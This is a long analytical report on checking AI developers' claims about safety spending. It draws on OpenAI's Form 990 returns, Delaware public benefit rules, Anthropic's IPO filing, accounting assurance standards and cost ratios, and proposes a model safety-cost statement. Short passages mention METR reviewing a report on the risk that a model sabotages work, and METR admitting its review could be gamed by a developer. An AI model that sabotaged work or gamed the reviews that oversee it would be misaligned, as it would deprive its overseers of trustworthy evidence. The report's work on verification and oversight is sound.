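OpenAI's 2018 tax return covered the whole laboratory, so its totals limit what the company could credibly claim to have spent on safety that year. For example, a reader could have refuted a claim of $20 million in pay for safety researchers, because all salaries totaled $13.2 million. Siviq, a site that republishes tax data, lists another $36.1 million as "other expenses", which include computing and rent. Neither figure separates safety from capability research.

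Even a signed tax return needs careful reading. OpenAI reported 2018 revenue of $30.0 million in its audited accounts and $50.0 million on its tax return, and a single $20 million adjustment explains the difference. The same safety spending would look two thirds larger as a share of the audited revenue than as a share of the revenue on the return.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company and moved its research there. The nonprofit's spending fell by 94 percent in a year, and its salary line turned negative, probably because the new company paid back some staff costs. The nonprofit kept paying a few technical staff directly until 2022, including Reiichiro Nakano, who received $196,272 in 2021. From the 2023 return onwards, researchers' pay appears only in a column for compensation from related organisations, which covers directors, officers and a few of the best-paid employees. For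 2023, the year of the 20 percent pledge, that column lists $300,000 for Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team. The nonprofit spent $2.9 million in total that year.

Most of what remained was grant-making. By 2024 the nonprofit had one employee. OpenAI's *Form 990* for that year reports programme spending of $7,672,066, of which $7,610,333 was grants, leaving $61,733 for its own programme work. Grants also made up $10.3 million of the $10.9 million programme in OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020, and $2.64 million of $2.68 million in OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2023. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which draws on the company's audited accounts, puts OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024 at $7.81 billion, about a thousand times the nonprofit's total spending.

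Between 2019 and October 2025, OpenAI's business was neither a nonprofit nor a PBC. Neither kind of filing therefore covered its research during the Superalignment team's ten months, and the public returns can't settle the dispute over the 20 percent of computing power OpenAI promised the team.

### The OpenAI Foundation since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the Foundation's stake in the business at about $130 billion. The nonprofit had reported total assets of $14.7 million at the end of 2024.

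The OpenAI Foundation has said it expects to invest at least $1 billion within a year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. Part of that money counts towards a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. Resilience, which means preparing society for problems AI may cause, is the closest of these categories to safety, but both sums combine it with medical research. An outsider would need to know how much will go to resilience and by when.

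The word "invest" also makes the pledge harder to check. A grant to a university appears in the return as spending. If the Foundation instead buys shares in a drug company, the purchase may count towards the pledge, but it doesn't raise reported spending because the Foundation has exchanged one asset for another.

The largest round of giving in the Foundation's first weeks was $40.5 million, or 0.03 percent of its $130 billion stake. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported awards to 208 organisations for purposes such as job training for young people, AI literacy and mental health support for veterans. None of the purposes Bloomberg names is safety research.

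The return for 2025 is the first to cover the new structure. A nonprofit that reports by calendar year can file as late as mid-November of the following year, so a payment made in January may not appear in a return for 22 months. Kindora, a website for people seeking grants, already lists awards from 2025, including $1 million to Meridian Prime and a grant to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that also received one in 2024. Kindora says its data come from Form 990-PF, which private foundations file. But Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, argues that the organisation is still a public charity, which would file the ordinary Form 990. Kindora's list is therefore unconfirmed until someone compares it with the return.

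If the OpenAI Foundation were classified as a private foundation, US law would require it to pay out about 5 percent of its investment assets every year. On a $130 billion stake, that would be $6.5 billion, more than six times the $1 billion it has planned. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that OpenAI defends keeping the shares by arguing that the Foundation will be able to give more as the company grows.

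### Conditions from the attorneys general

State attorneys general oversee charities, so OpenAI needed those of Delaware and California to accept its restructuring. Both did so in October 2025, with conditions. Under the conditions published by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, the nonprofit appoints and can remove the PBC's directors. When those directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit keeps its Safety and Security Committee, which can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI must also notify Jennings's office before making significant changes to its governance.

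These terms cover who makes decisions and don't require OpenAI to report what it spends on safety. They could still help verify a claimed delay. If the committee ordered OpenAI to hold a model back, its minutes would contain a date, a reason and probably the launch plan that the order overrode. The minutes would be much better evidence than a later company statement, but the committee would have to release them or let an auditor read them.

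### What a Delaware benefit statement contains

Under the Delaware Code, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to Unit of Impact's *Delaware*, the statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress towards them, objective facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. Because the board chooses both the objectives and the standards, a company that picks easy measures can produce an accurate statement that omits what it spent or gave up for safety.

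A company can also fill the statement with topics other than safety, such as parental leave and charity runs. Cooley GO's *PBC Reporting*, a law firm's guide, lists employees, customers, suppliers and the local community among the people whose interests the statement should cover.

According to FindLaw's *§ 366. Periodic statements and third-party certification*, Delaware lets a PBC's charter or bylaws require more frequent statements, publication, or an outside standard or certification, but does not mandate any of these. The D.C. Code is stricter and requires a benefit corporation to report every year and post the report on its website. However, the company may remove directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information from the posted version, and checking safety costs requires that information.

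Stockholders can sue a PBC's board for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, and Anthropic's stock market listing made this much easier. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less (CounselStack, *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Two percent of that is $30 billion, so the listing reduced the minimum holding needed to sue by a factor of 15,000.

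A lawsuit that got past its early stages could bring out internal budgets and launch plans, the documents an outsider most needs to show what the developer would otherwise have done. But getting that far is hard because, unless a PBC's charter says otherwise, Delaware law doesn't treat a failure to meet the balancing requirement as bad faith or disloyalty when the directors have no conflict of interest.

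In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". There are few precedents. The publicly traded PBCs the article names, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic, and none develops frontier AI.

OpenAI's PBC must produce its first statement by about October 2027, two years after the restructuring, but Delaware law does not require it to publish the statement. xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 but had given up that status by May 2024. Google DeepMind's parent and Meta are ordinary corporations, which don't have to produce either document.

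### Anthropic's Public Benefit Report

Anthropic has gone further than Delaware requires by publishing its 2026 report and saying it will issue one every year. The charter purpose it reports on has changed once. Willison (2026) found that the first version, from 2021, referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later ones refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Both versions use the word "responsibly" to describe how Anthropic will develop AI, which gives a board wide discretion over what to measure.

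Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* organises that purpose into five pillars, each a description of a world the company wants:

1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
2. Developers everywhere follow safe practices, with regulation behind them.
3. Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace.
4. AI brings economic growth that lets everyone pursue a good life.
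5. People everywhere share in AI's benefits.

Two of the five pillars concern safety, and both describe outcomes. Anthropic could spend heavily on alignment research and still be far from achieving the first pillar, or it could get closer because a rival or a university made a discovery. Progress on the pillars therefore can't show what Anthropic gave up.

The numbers in Daniela Amodei's foreword are also measures of results. People defending computer systems used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software, and a team in Burkina Faso used it to spot a surge of 25,000 pneumonia cases. An outsider could check the first number by asking for a random sample of the flaws. Even if all the flaws were genuine, the number would show how useful Claude is to its customers without showing what Anthropic spent to make it safe. Anthropic's main figure for safety resources,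 an estimate of 6 percent of research compute, comes from a separate publication.

The report ends with a commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, are independent of management and investors and own no shares in the company. Their comment should count for more than management's own praise, but it doesn't provide the assurance an audit would.

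According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Trust can demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models, but had not asked for one. Such an audit might check how well the company measured a danger without examining what it spent on safety.

### The public benefit fund

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's October list of safety decisions that cost the company dearly included Anthropic's pledge of 5 percent of its shares. That stake is worth $75 billion at the valuation of the November share sale, far more than any other amount a developer has attached to a claim about what it gave up for safety. The board may add another 2 percent for each 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline.

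Anthropic's examples for the fund are large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers displaced by AI, so none of the $75 billion counts as a safety cost yet.

Anthropic set the fund up as a company it wholly owns, instead of a tax-exempt nonprofit, so that it could choose freely among forms of giving. As a side effect, the fund does not have to file a Form 990. The OpenAI Foundation must disclose its grants each year, but outsiders will know what Anthropic's fund gives away only if Anthropic tells them.

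### Testing a claim against the filings

Form 990 is most useful for checking grants. If the OpenAI Foundation claimed to have given $100 million to AI safety in 2026, a reader could add up the grants to organisations that do safety work, using the schedule of recipients in that year's return. Recipients can confirm what they received. Because the form's layout stays the same every year, a reader can also compare several returns to see whether the Foundation has started to describe an old programme as safety.

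The return has much less information about staff, since it gives the pay of only a few people and the headcount of the nonprofit alone. It contains nothing about chip-hours or launch dates. It also won't cover the company's safety research, even though the Foundation controls the company, because a nonprofit lists its related companies without breaking down their spending.

A board could choose to cover all of this in a benefit statement. Suppose Anthropic's board adopted the share of research compute used for safety as one of its standards, with a fixed counting rule and measured over a full year. Delaware law would then require the company to give its stockholders objective facts about that share at least every two years. The board could still drop the standard later, but stockholders would be able to see that it had.

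## What company accounts show and what auditors could add

A company that sells shares to the US public must publish accounts and have an independent accounting firm audit the yearly ones. The accounts consist of an income statement (revenue and expenses), a balance sheet, a statement of cash flows, and notes. The audit is the strictest existing check on AI developers' spending. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly in all material respects, meaning without errors large enough to matter to an investor.

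In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) called Anthropic's October registration statement the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company. However, Rijo notes that the statements for the nine months to September 2026 are unaudited. Those months include the four-month hold on Mythos and the July week on which Anthropic's 6 percent figure is based.

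### The expense lines in Anthropic's filing

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. The "everything else" row is what remains after subtraction.

| | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16,286 | 16,956 |
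| Compute and infrastructure | 8,945 | 9,863 |
| Everything else | 8,034 | 7,660 |
| Operating loss | 693 | 567 |

None of the expense lines that reporters and analysts have quoted from the filing lists safety spending separately. Spending on the chips that safety researchers use belongs in the compute line, and their salaries belong in the other lines with everyone else's.

The filing also includes what Anthropic calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by compute and infrastructure expense. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives it as 2.08 for the second quarter, and Sacra reports a fall to 1.72 in the third. More safety research would lower this ratio, but so would a larger training run or higher rent. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which it said cost significantly more than compute under its long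 contracts. If it had blamed safety work instead, readers could not have checked this without the job records.

One entry that bears on safety cost claims is Anthropic's $2.0 billion charge in the third quarter for matching employees' donations to charity. Some of that money may go to AI safety organisations, but the recipients can't be identified from the charge. The charge was also non-cash, so Anthropic did not pay it out that quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's adjusted operating margin of 15 percent excludes the charge. A reader who counts the donations as something Anthropic gave up would therefore need to look at the unadjusted loss.

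Sacra also reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, a rough ceiling on any claim about sales lost by banning dangerous users in that period. The true cost would be lower, because some of these customers may have broken rules unrelated to safety, and because Anthropic could use the same chips to serve other customers.

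A pause saves a developer little money because it must still pay for most of the compute it has contracted. According to Tully, Anthropic's filing lists seven compute contracts worth $630 billion in total, and the company can't cancel 70 percent of that amount. Almost all of the cost of a pause is therefore opportunity cost, which accounts don't record.

### What other companies' filings reveal

A supplier's filing can disclose a bill that its customer has kept private. In May 2026, five months before Anthropic published any accounts, SpaceX disclosed in its registration statement that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for chips in its Colossus data centres. Willison (2026) highlighted the passage. The fee was lower in May and June while SpaceX brought the chips into service. At the full rate, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion from July to September,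 more than a third of the compute expense it later reported for that quarter.

Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic claims it has slowed down by using fewer chips, an outsider could check SpaceX's later filings for a cancelled or smaller contract.

SpaceX also owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. According to SpaceX's filing, Grok 5 was in training at Colossus II, but xAI's costs are now combined with those of a rocket and satellite internet business, and any safety spending is a tiny part of the total. The rental price is more useful, because it shows what SpaceX gives up when it keeps chips for itself. One percent of the capacity that Anthropic rents would earn $12.5 million a month. If xAI used that much capacity for safety research, it could reasonably claim the lost rent as an opportunity cost, provided that a customer was waiting for the chips.

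Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have published audited accounts for many years, but these contain even less detail about AI safety. Alphabet reported $49.3 billion of research and development expenses for 2024, and Meta reported $43.9 billion. Each figure is a single line covering everything from chatbots to hardware. Alphabet puts the cost of developing its general AI models in a category called Alphabet-level activities, together with philanthropy and some legal and personnel costs. Meta divides its business into apps and virtual reality, and most of its AI work belongs to the apps division.

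OpenAI has not filed accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but its audited results for 2025 reached the public through the press. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so it has to include a share of OpenAI's losses in its own results. In October 2025 it reported that this had reduced its profit for one quarter by $3.1 billion. An outsider can use such entries to estimate how much a private developer is losing, but not what it spent the money on.

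Epoch AI divides total spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else. It could not separate staff costs at Anthropic, and it has no separate category for safety. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic had not yet filed its contracts to buy compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although SEC rules require companies to disclose such contracts. The contracts could show what a chip-hour costs, which outsiders need to know to convert the share of compute used for safety into dollars.

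### Why the accounts have no safety line

US accounting rules require companies to record most research and development as an expense in the year it happens and to disclose the total, but not what the research was about. A company that buys chips instead of renting them spreads their cost over their useful life and counts the share of that cost that goes to research as a research expense.

A newer rule, ASU 2024-03, will add a different kind of detail by requiring listed companies to break down their main expense lines in the notes to their accounts. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, issued it in November 2024. It applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, so most companies will first follow it in their 2027 accounts, published in early 2028.

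The new breakdown sorts expenses by type, such as employee pay, purchases of inventory and depreciation (the yearly share of the cost of equipment). Under the new rule, a lab that spends $10 billion on research and development might report $2 billion of pay, $1 billion of depreciation on its own chips, and $7 billion of other costs, mostly rented chips, which it only has to describe in words. The safety team's costs are spread across all three amounts, so a reader can't work them out. The rule would still help to check a claim, since a lab that reports $2 billion of research pay can't have paid its safety researchers $3 billion.

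An SEC rule requires a company to describe the material effects that complying with government regulations, including environmental ones, may have on its capital spending, earnings and competitive position. The rule covers only costs that the law imposes. If a law such as California's SB 53 made a developer spend a material amount on safety reporting, the developer would have to describe the effect, but it would not have to describe alignment research that it chose to do. Voluntary decisions could fall under a separate requirement to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are likely to affect results, which might cover a long launch delay but would not cover a small safety team.

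### Liability for statements in a prospectus

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contained a false or misleading statement of a material fact when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. The accounting firm is liable only for the parts it audited. Investors can recover up to the difference between the price they paid, capped at the offering price, and the value of the shares when they sue. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so the potential damages are very large.

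This gives Anthropic's lawyers a strong reason to check statements such as the one about delaying pretraining for more than a month. The filing's first page carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate, and that it is a crime to suggest otherwise. The auditor's opinion doesn't cover the pretraining statement, because it is not part of the financial statements.

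A company has to keep such text up to date until the registration takes effect. Rijo reports that on 2 November Anthropic added a warning that it might "imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration. Eight days later, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold.

Section 11 protects investors, who may not care if a company exaggerated its safety spending. If a developer claimed to have spent $500 million on safety when it had spent $100 million, and its share price didn't fall when this came out, investors would have no loss to recover. Some might even be pleased that the money had gone into products. Courts also tend to treat vague self-praise as too general to mislead anyone. Amodei's "substantial fraction of our efforts" would have carried little legal risk in the prospectus, while a percentage might have led to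 a lawsuit. So liability makes specific claims more believable but also discourages companies from making them.

### A model safety cost statement

A developer could publish a short statement with its quarterly results. The example below uses invented entries for the imaginary lab with 10,000 chips from the discussion of chip records.

| Line | Entry | Records behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Period | 1 January to 31 March 2027 | Same quarter as the accounts |
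| 2. Definition | Safety work is work whose only purpose is to reduce harm from AI models; rule last changed on 1 January 2027 | Written rule and earlier versions |
| 3. Safety compute | 1.6 million chip-hours | Sealed job logs |
| 4. Compute with mixed purposes | 0.9 million chip-hours, none of it in line 3 | Job logs and project descriptions |
| 5. Staff | 24 full-time equivalents on safety only, 15 on mixed work | Payroll and dated team lists |
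| 6. Payments to outsiders | $3 million to testing firms, $1 million in research grants | Invoices and bank records |
| 7. Delays | Pretraining of one model moved from 1 February to 1 March to improve protection of its weights | Launch plan of November 2026 and job logs |
| 8. Earlier plan | 1.0 million chip-hours for safety | Budget of September 2026, before the lab promised to do more |
| 9. Offsetting income | $2 million from selected customers using a withheld model | Sales records |
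| 10. Relabelled work | 0.2 million chip-hours in line 3 that the old rule counted as product testing | History of each label |
| 11. Totals for scaling | 20 million chip-hours, 300 staff, $90 million of expenses, $60 million of revenue | Accounts and suppliers' invoices |

The lab would probably mention only line 3 in its press release, which is 1.6 million chip-hours, or 8 percent of its compute. But the lab had planned 1.0 million of those hours before it made its promise, and another 0.2 million are existing work that it relabeled. The promise therefore added 0.4 million chip-hours, or 2 percent of the lab's compute.

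The statement gives compute in chip-hours because converting it to dollars requires choosing a price. If the lab pays $2 per chip-hour under its long contracts and $4 for chips rented at short notice, the same safety compute could be valued at $3.2 million or $6.4 million. A lab that wants to publish a dollar figure should use the average price it paid that quarter and state it. The statement also leaves out sales lost through the delay in line 7. The lab could estimate them in a note that states its assumptions, but an auditor should not give an opinion on that estimate as if it were a record.

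### What an opinion on it would mean

Accountants already have standards for checking statements other than financial accounts, and the main international one is ISAE 3000. Before starting, the practitioner has to decide whether the criteria (the written rules behind the statement) are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The rule in line 2 should pass. A rule that counted all product testing as safety work would not be neutral, and a practitioner should refuse to give an opinion based on it.

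ISSA 5000, a newer standard for reports on sustainability, applies to periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so it could cover the example quarter. It was designed for environmental, social and governance information, and a developer could argue that safety spending is a social matter. Practitioners who are not accountants may use it if they meet comparable rules on ethics and quality control, which matters because few accountants could tell an alignment experiment from a capability experiment. In the United States, the accounting profession's attestation standards allow similar work.

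These standards have two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, which US accountants call a review, the practitioner mostly asks questions and looks for figures that don't fit together, then concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the level of a financial audit, the practitioner tests the company's controls, traces a sample of entries back to the original records, and gives an opinion on whether the statement is materially correct. If the practitioner decided that an error of 5 percent in line 3 would be material, the sample of 59 chip-hours described earlier would be about the minimum.

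Different lines could have different levels of assurance. For the example, the opinion might read:

> In our opinion, lines 1 to 6 and line 11 follow the company's published criteria in all material respects. We did less work on lines 7 to 10, and nothing came to our attention to suggest that they depart from those criteria.

US accountants can also agree to carry out specific checks and report what they find without giving an opinion. This would be a cheap way to start for a developer that has never published such a statement. An accountant could add up the job logs, compare the total with the suppliers' invoices, and list the differences.

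Line 4 is the hardest to assure, because joint costs can be split in more than one reasonable way. US accounting has a strict rule for one kind of joint cost. When a charity sends a letter that both educates the public and asks for money, it may count part of the cost as charitable work only if the letter passes tests of purpose, audience and content. If the letter fails any of them, the whole cost counts as fundraising. A similar rule for AI developers would treat mixed work as capability research unless the project passed tests that the company had published beforehand. The tests could require, for example, that the company had approved the project for a safety reason and that the project measured a danger.

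### Who could check it

An accounting firm could check most of the statement. Its staff know how to match invoices to payments, confirm that an employee was on the payroll in February, and find out who can change an entry in a database. They would ask whether the person who labels the jobs has a bonus that depends on the safety share. However, they might not be able to tell whether a job in line 3 was labeled correctly, even after reading its code.

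Technical evaluators have the opposite strengths. ISAE 3000 lets the practitioner rely on an outside expert, although the practitioner remains solely responsible for the conclusion. An accounting firm could therefore sign the opinion and hire an organisation such as METR to judge the sampled jobs.

METR has already reviewed Anthropic's work with different amounts of access. In March 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work (METR 2026). Anthropic had given METR the unredacted report, and the review also covered what Anthropic had removed from the public version. In May, METR reviewed the section of another Anthropic risk report about AI that automates research. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions.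 METR published this criticism even though it needs Anthropic's cooperation, which is a good sign for METR's independence.

The section METR reviewed relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR had seen some of this evidence but had not reviewed whether it was appropriate to leave it out. An auditor's opinion on a safety cost statement should also cover the decision to withhold evidence. Otherwise, the company could publish the records that suit it and call the rest confidential.

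METR went further in its 11-week assessment of Anthropic's pace, published in November 2026. It produced its own estimate instead of checking a figure that Anthropic had reported. Accountants call this a direct engagement, because the practitioner does the measuring. The method would suit measuring a safety share, because METR could choose the period and count the hours itself, and Anthropic would have no headline figure to defend.

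Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. Readers of a financial audit don't see the working papers either, but they know that the audit firm needs a licence, follows published standards, can be sued, and has its work inspected by regulators. METR's readers can rely only on its reputation and reasoning. After reviewing an Anthropic sabotage report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

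A safety cost statement also gives a company less reason to redact. Evidence about how AI speeds up research could help competitors copy the method, as Anthropic argued, but they would learn very little from the number of chip-hours spent on safety tests. The total in line 11 is more sensitive, because competitors would like to know how much compute a lab has. The practitioner could confirm the total privately and let the lab publish only percentages, as long as the opinion stated that the total was complete.

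An evaluator that took 11 weeks to review each quarterly statement would be at the company almost all year. Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators may therefore be more practical than repeated reviews. Mowshowitz read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

Embedded evaluators could also see things that an auditor arriving after the quarter ends would miss. They could save a dated copy of a launch plan before anyone had a reason to change it, which would help establish what would have happened without a delay. They could record each time managers turned down a safety team's request for more chips. If OpenAI had let in such evaluators in 2023, their notes would probably have settled the argument over the Superalignment team's compute.

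People who work inside a company for years may start to see things its way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and for this reason it moves them to another site after at most seven years. Those inspectors work for the government and have a legal right of access, whereas Anthropic's evaluators would be there by invitation. Anthropic could make its invitation more credible with a contract that lets the evaluators choose which records to read, publish their opinion without the company's approval, and announce it if Anthropic ends their access early.

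## Choosing what to compare the cost with

Even if an auditor confirmed that a developer spent $400 million on safety, readers wouldn't know whether that was a lot. They would have to divide it by another figure, and the right one depends on what they want to find out.

| Divide the cost by | To find out |
|---|---|
| Revenue | How heavily the cost weighs on the business |
| Research spending or research compute | How much priority safety gets within research |
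| Profit or cash | Whether the company could afford more |
| Market value | How much of their stake the owners are giving up |
| Months of lead over rivals | How much of its competitive position the company gave up |
| Expected harm | Whether the sum is enough |

A company that barely breaks even can make its safety spending look extremely generous by dividing it by profit, while a critic can make the same spending look negligible by dividing it by the company's market value.

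### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic has not published a dollar figure for its safety work, but its accounts and its 6 percent estimate allow a rough calculation for January to June 2026:

> compute bill × share not used for paying customers × safety's share of research compute
> = $8.945 billion × 0.73 × 0.06 = $0.39 billion

The compute bill and the revenue figure below come from the October filing, as EconoTimes reported it. The 73 percent is the minimum Gan calculated from the same filing. The 6 percent is Anthropic's own figure for one week in July.

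| Denominator | Amount | Safety compute as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | 2.4% |
| All operating costs | $17.0 billion | 2.3% |
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | 4.4% |
| Compute not used for paying customers | $6.5 billion | 6% (assumed) |
| Company value, May 2026 | $965 billion | 0.04% |
| Company value, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | 0.03% |

The May value comes from a funding round described in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and the November value comes from Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Research spending in the accounting sense also includes researchers' pay, so it is probably between the $6.5 billion and the $17.0 billion. Safety compute would then be between 2.3 and 6 percent of research spending.

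All of these ratios depend on two weak inputs, the 6 percent and the 73 percent. The July week fell two weeks after the half-year ended, and safety's share may have been different in the spring. The cost would be $0.26 billion if the share was 4 percent and $0.52 billion if it was 8 percent.

The 73 percent is the share of compute, at minimum, that went to everything except paying customers, including free users and Anthropic's own staff using Claude. The 6 percent applies only to research. The cost would fall to $0.32 billion if research took 60 percent of all compute and rise to $0.43 billion if it took 80 percent.

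The total excludes salaries. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, which is a guess, every 100 researchers add $50 million to the half-year's total, or 0.3 percent of revenue. Allowing for errors in both shares, safety compute alone probably cost between 1 and 4 percent of revenue. That range is narrow enough to rule out a claim of 20 percent, but too wide to show whether Anthropic spends more than a rival that reports 3 percent.

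The $0.39 billion is also only what Anthropic paid for the chips. It earned its $16.3 billion of revenue using at most $2.4 billion of compute, or at least $6.70 for every dollar of compute. At that rate, the safety chips would have brought in about $2.6 billion, or 16 percent of revenue. New customers would probably have paid less than existing ones. In Gan's model, the last unit of compute given to customers is worth half the average unit, which would reduce the lost revenue to $1.3 billion, or 8 percent. Both estimates assume that customers were waiting for the chips. The burden on the business was therefore 2.4 percent of revenue if the reader counts the out-of-pocket cost, or closer to 8 percent if the reader counts the opportunity cost.

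### What share of compute goes to research

Safety's share of a developer's total compute depends partly on how much of that compute goes to research, so it can rise or fall even if the developer's priorities within research stay the same. Epoch AI has estimated how much goes to research at two developers, and Gan collects the results. The last column below is hypothetical and applies Anthropic's 6 percent to both.

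| Developer and year | Research and development, share of compute spending | Safety's share of all compute, if it got 6% of research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | 3.0% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | 3.6% |

If OpenAI had kept the same priorities in both years, its safety share of all compute would still have fallen by a third because it was serving more customers. Research compute is therefore the better denominator for judging how seriously a lab's researchers take safety, while all compute is better for measuring how much of the whole company's resources go to safety.

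Epoch AI's figures are in dollars and include some safety work under research. Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts put at least 62 percent of 2025 compute spending outside serving paying customers. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic is consistent with this, because Gan's share includes free users and internal use as well as research. Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. This makes a safety share harder to check, because an auditor has to judge the labels on many experiments instead of a few large training runs.

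In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other leading AI researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent can't be compared directly with that third, because budgets include pay, and safety research usually needs more people and fewer chips than capability research. "Ethical use" also covers work that Anthropic left out of its figure.

### Ratios that mislead

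The most common mistake is to compare the cost with a figure that covers different months. Dividing the half-year's $0.39 billion by the annual run rate of $47 billion that R&D World reported for late May gives 0.8 percent, a third of the true ratio. Dividing it by first-quarter revenue, about $4.7 billion, gives 8 percent. When revenue more than doubles from one quarter to the next, even a few weeks' difference matters.

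Comparing safety spending with a company's market value causes a different problem. Market value is an estimate of everything the company will ever earn, while safety spending is a yearly amount, so dividing spending by value nearly always gives a tiny number. Market values also change quickly. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, up from the $83 set the evening before, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. That rise alone cut safety spending as a share of company value by about a quarter overnight, with no change in the safety work.

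A better measure of what the owners give up is how much safety spending reduces future profits. Suppose a company expects to keep 30 percent of its revenue as profit in the long run, and safety costs 2.4 percent of revenue every year. Without that cost, it would keep 32.4 percent, so safety spending reduces its profit by about 7 percent, and its value by the same percentage if nothing else changes. That is almost 200 times the 0.04 percent in the table above. The 30 percent is invented, and the calculation ignores any sales that a reputation for safety brings in. Market value is a reasonable denominator for a one-off transfer of shares, such as Anthropic's pledge of 5 percent of its stock, because both are amounts of wealth rather than yearly spending.

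When a company is growing, it can be hard to see that safety is costing more or has become a lower priority. Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same period a year earlier. If a lab with those expenses had cut safety from 10 percent of compute to 5 percent, its safety spending would still have risen from $0.44 billion to $0.94 billion. Its safety budget would have more than doubled while safety's share of compute halved, so a company should publish both numbers.

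Profit is unstable in a young company. Rijo reports an operating profit of $974 million for Anthropic's second quarter and a loss of $567 million for its third. If the 73 and 6 percent figures applied in both quarters, safety compute cost about $0.24 billion in the second, or about 25 percent of the operating profit, and about $0.43 billion in the third, when there was no profit to compare it with.

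Some losses also have little to do with running the business. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes rose in value because the company did, and Anthropic did not pay out that money. A company would mislead its readers if it cited a loss like this as proof that it couldn't afford more safety work.

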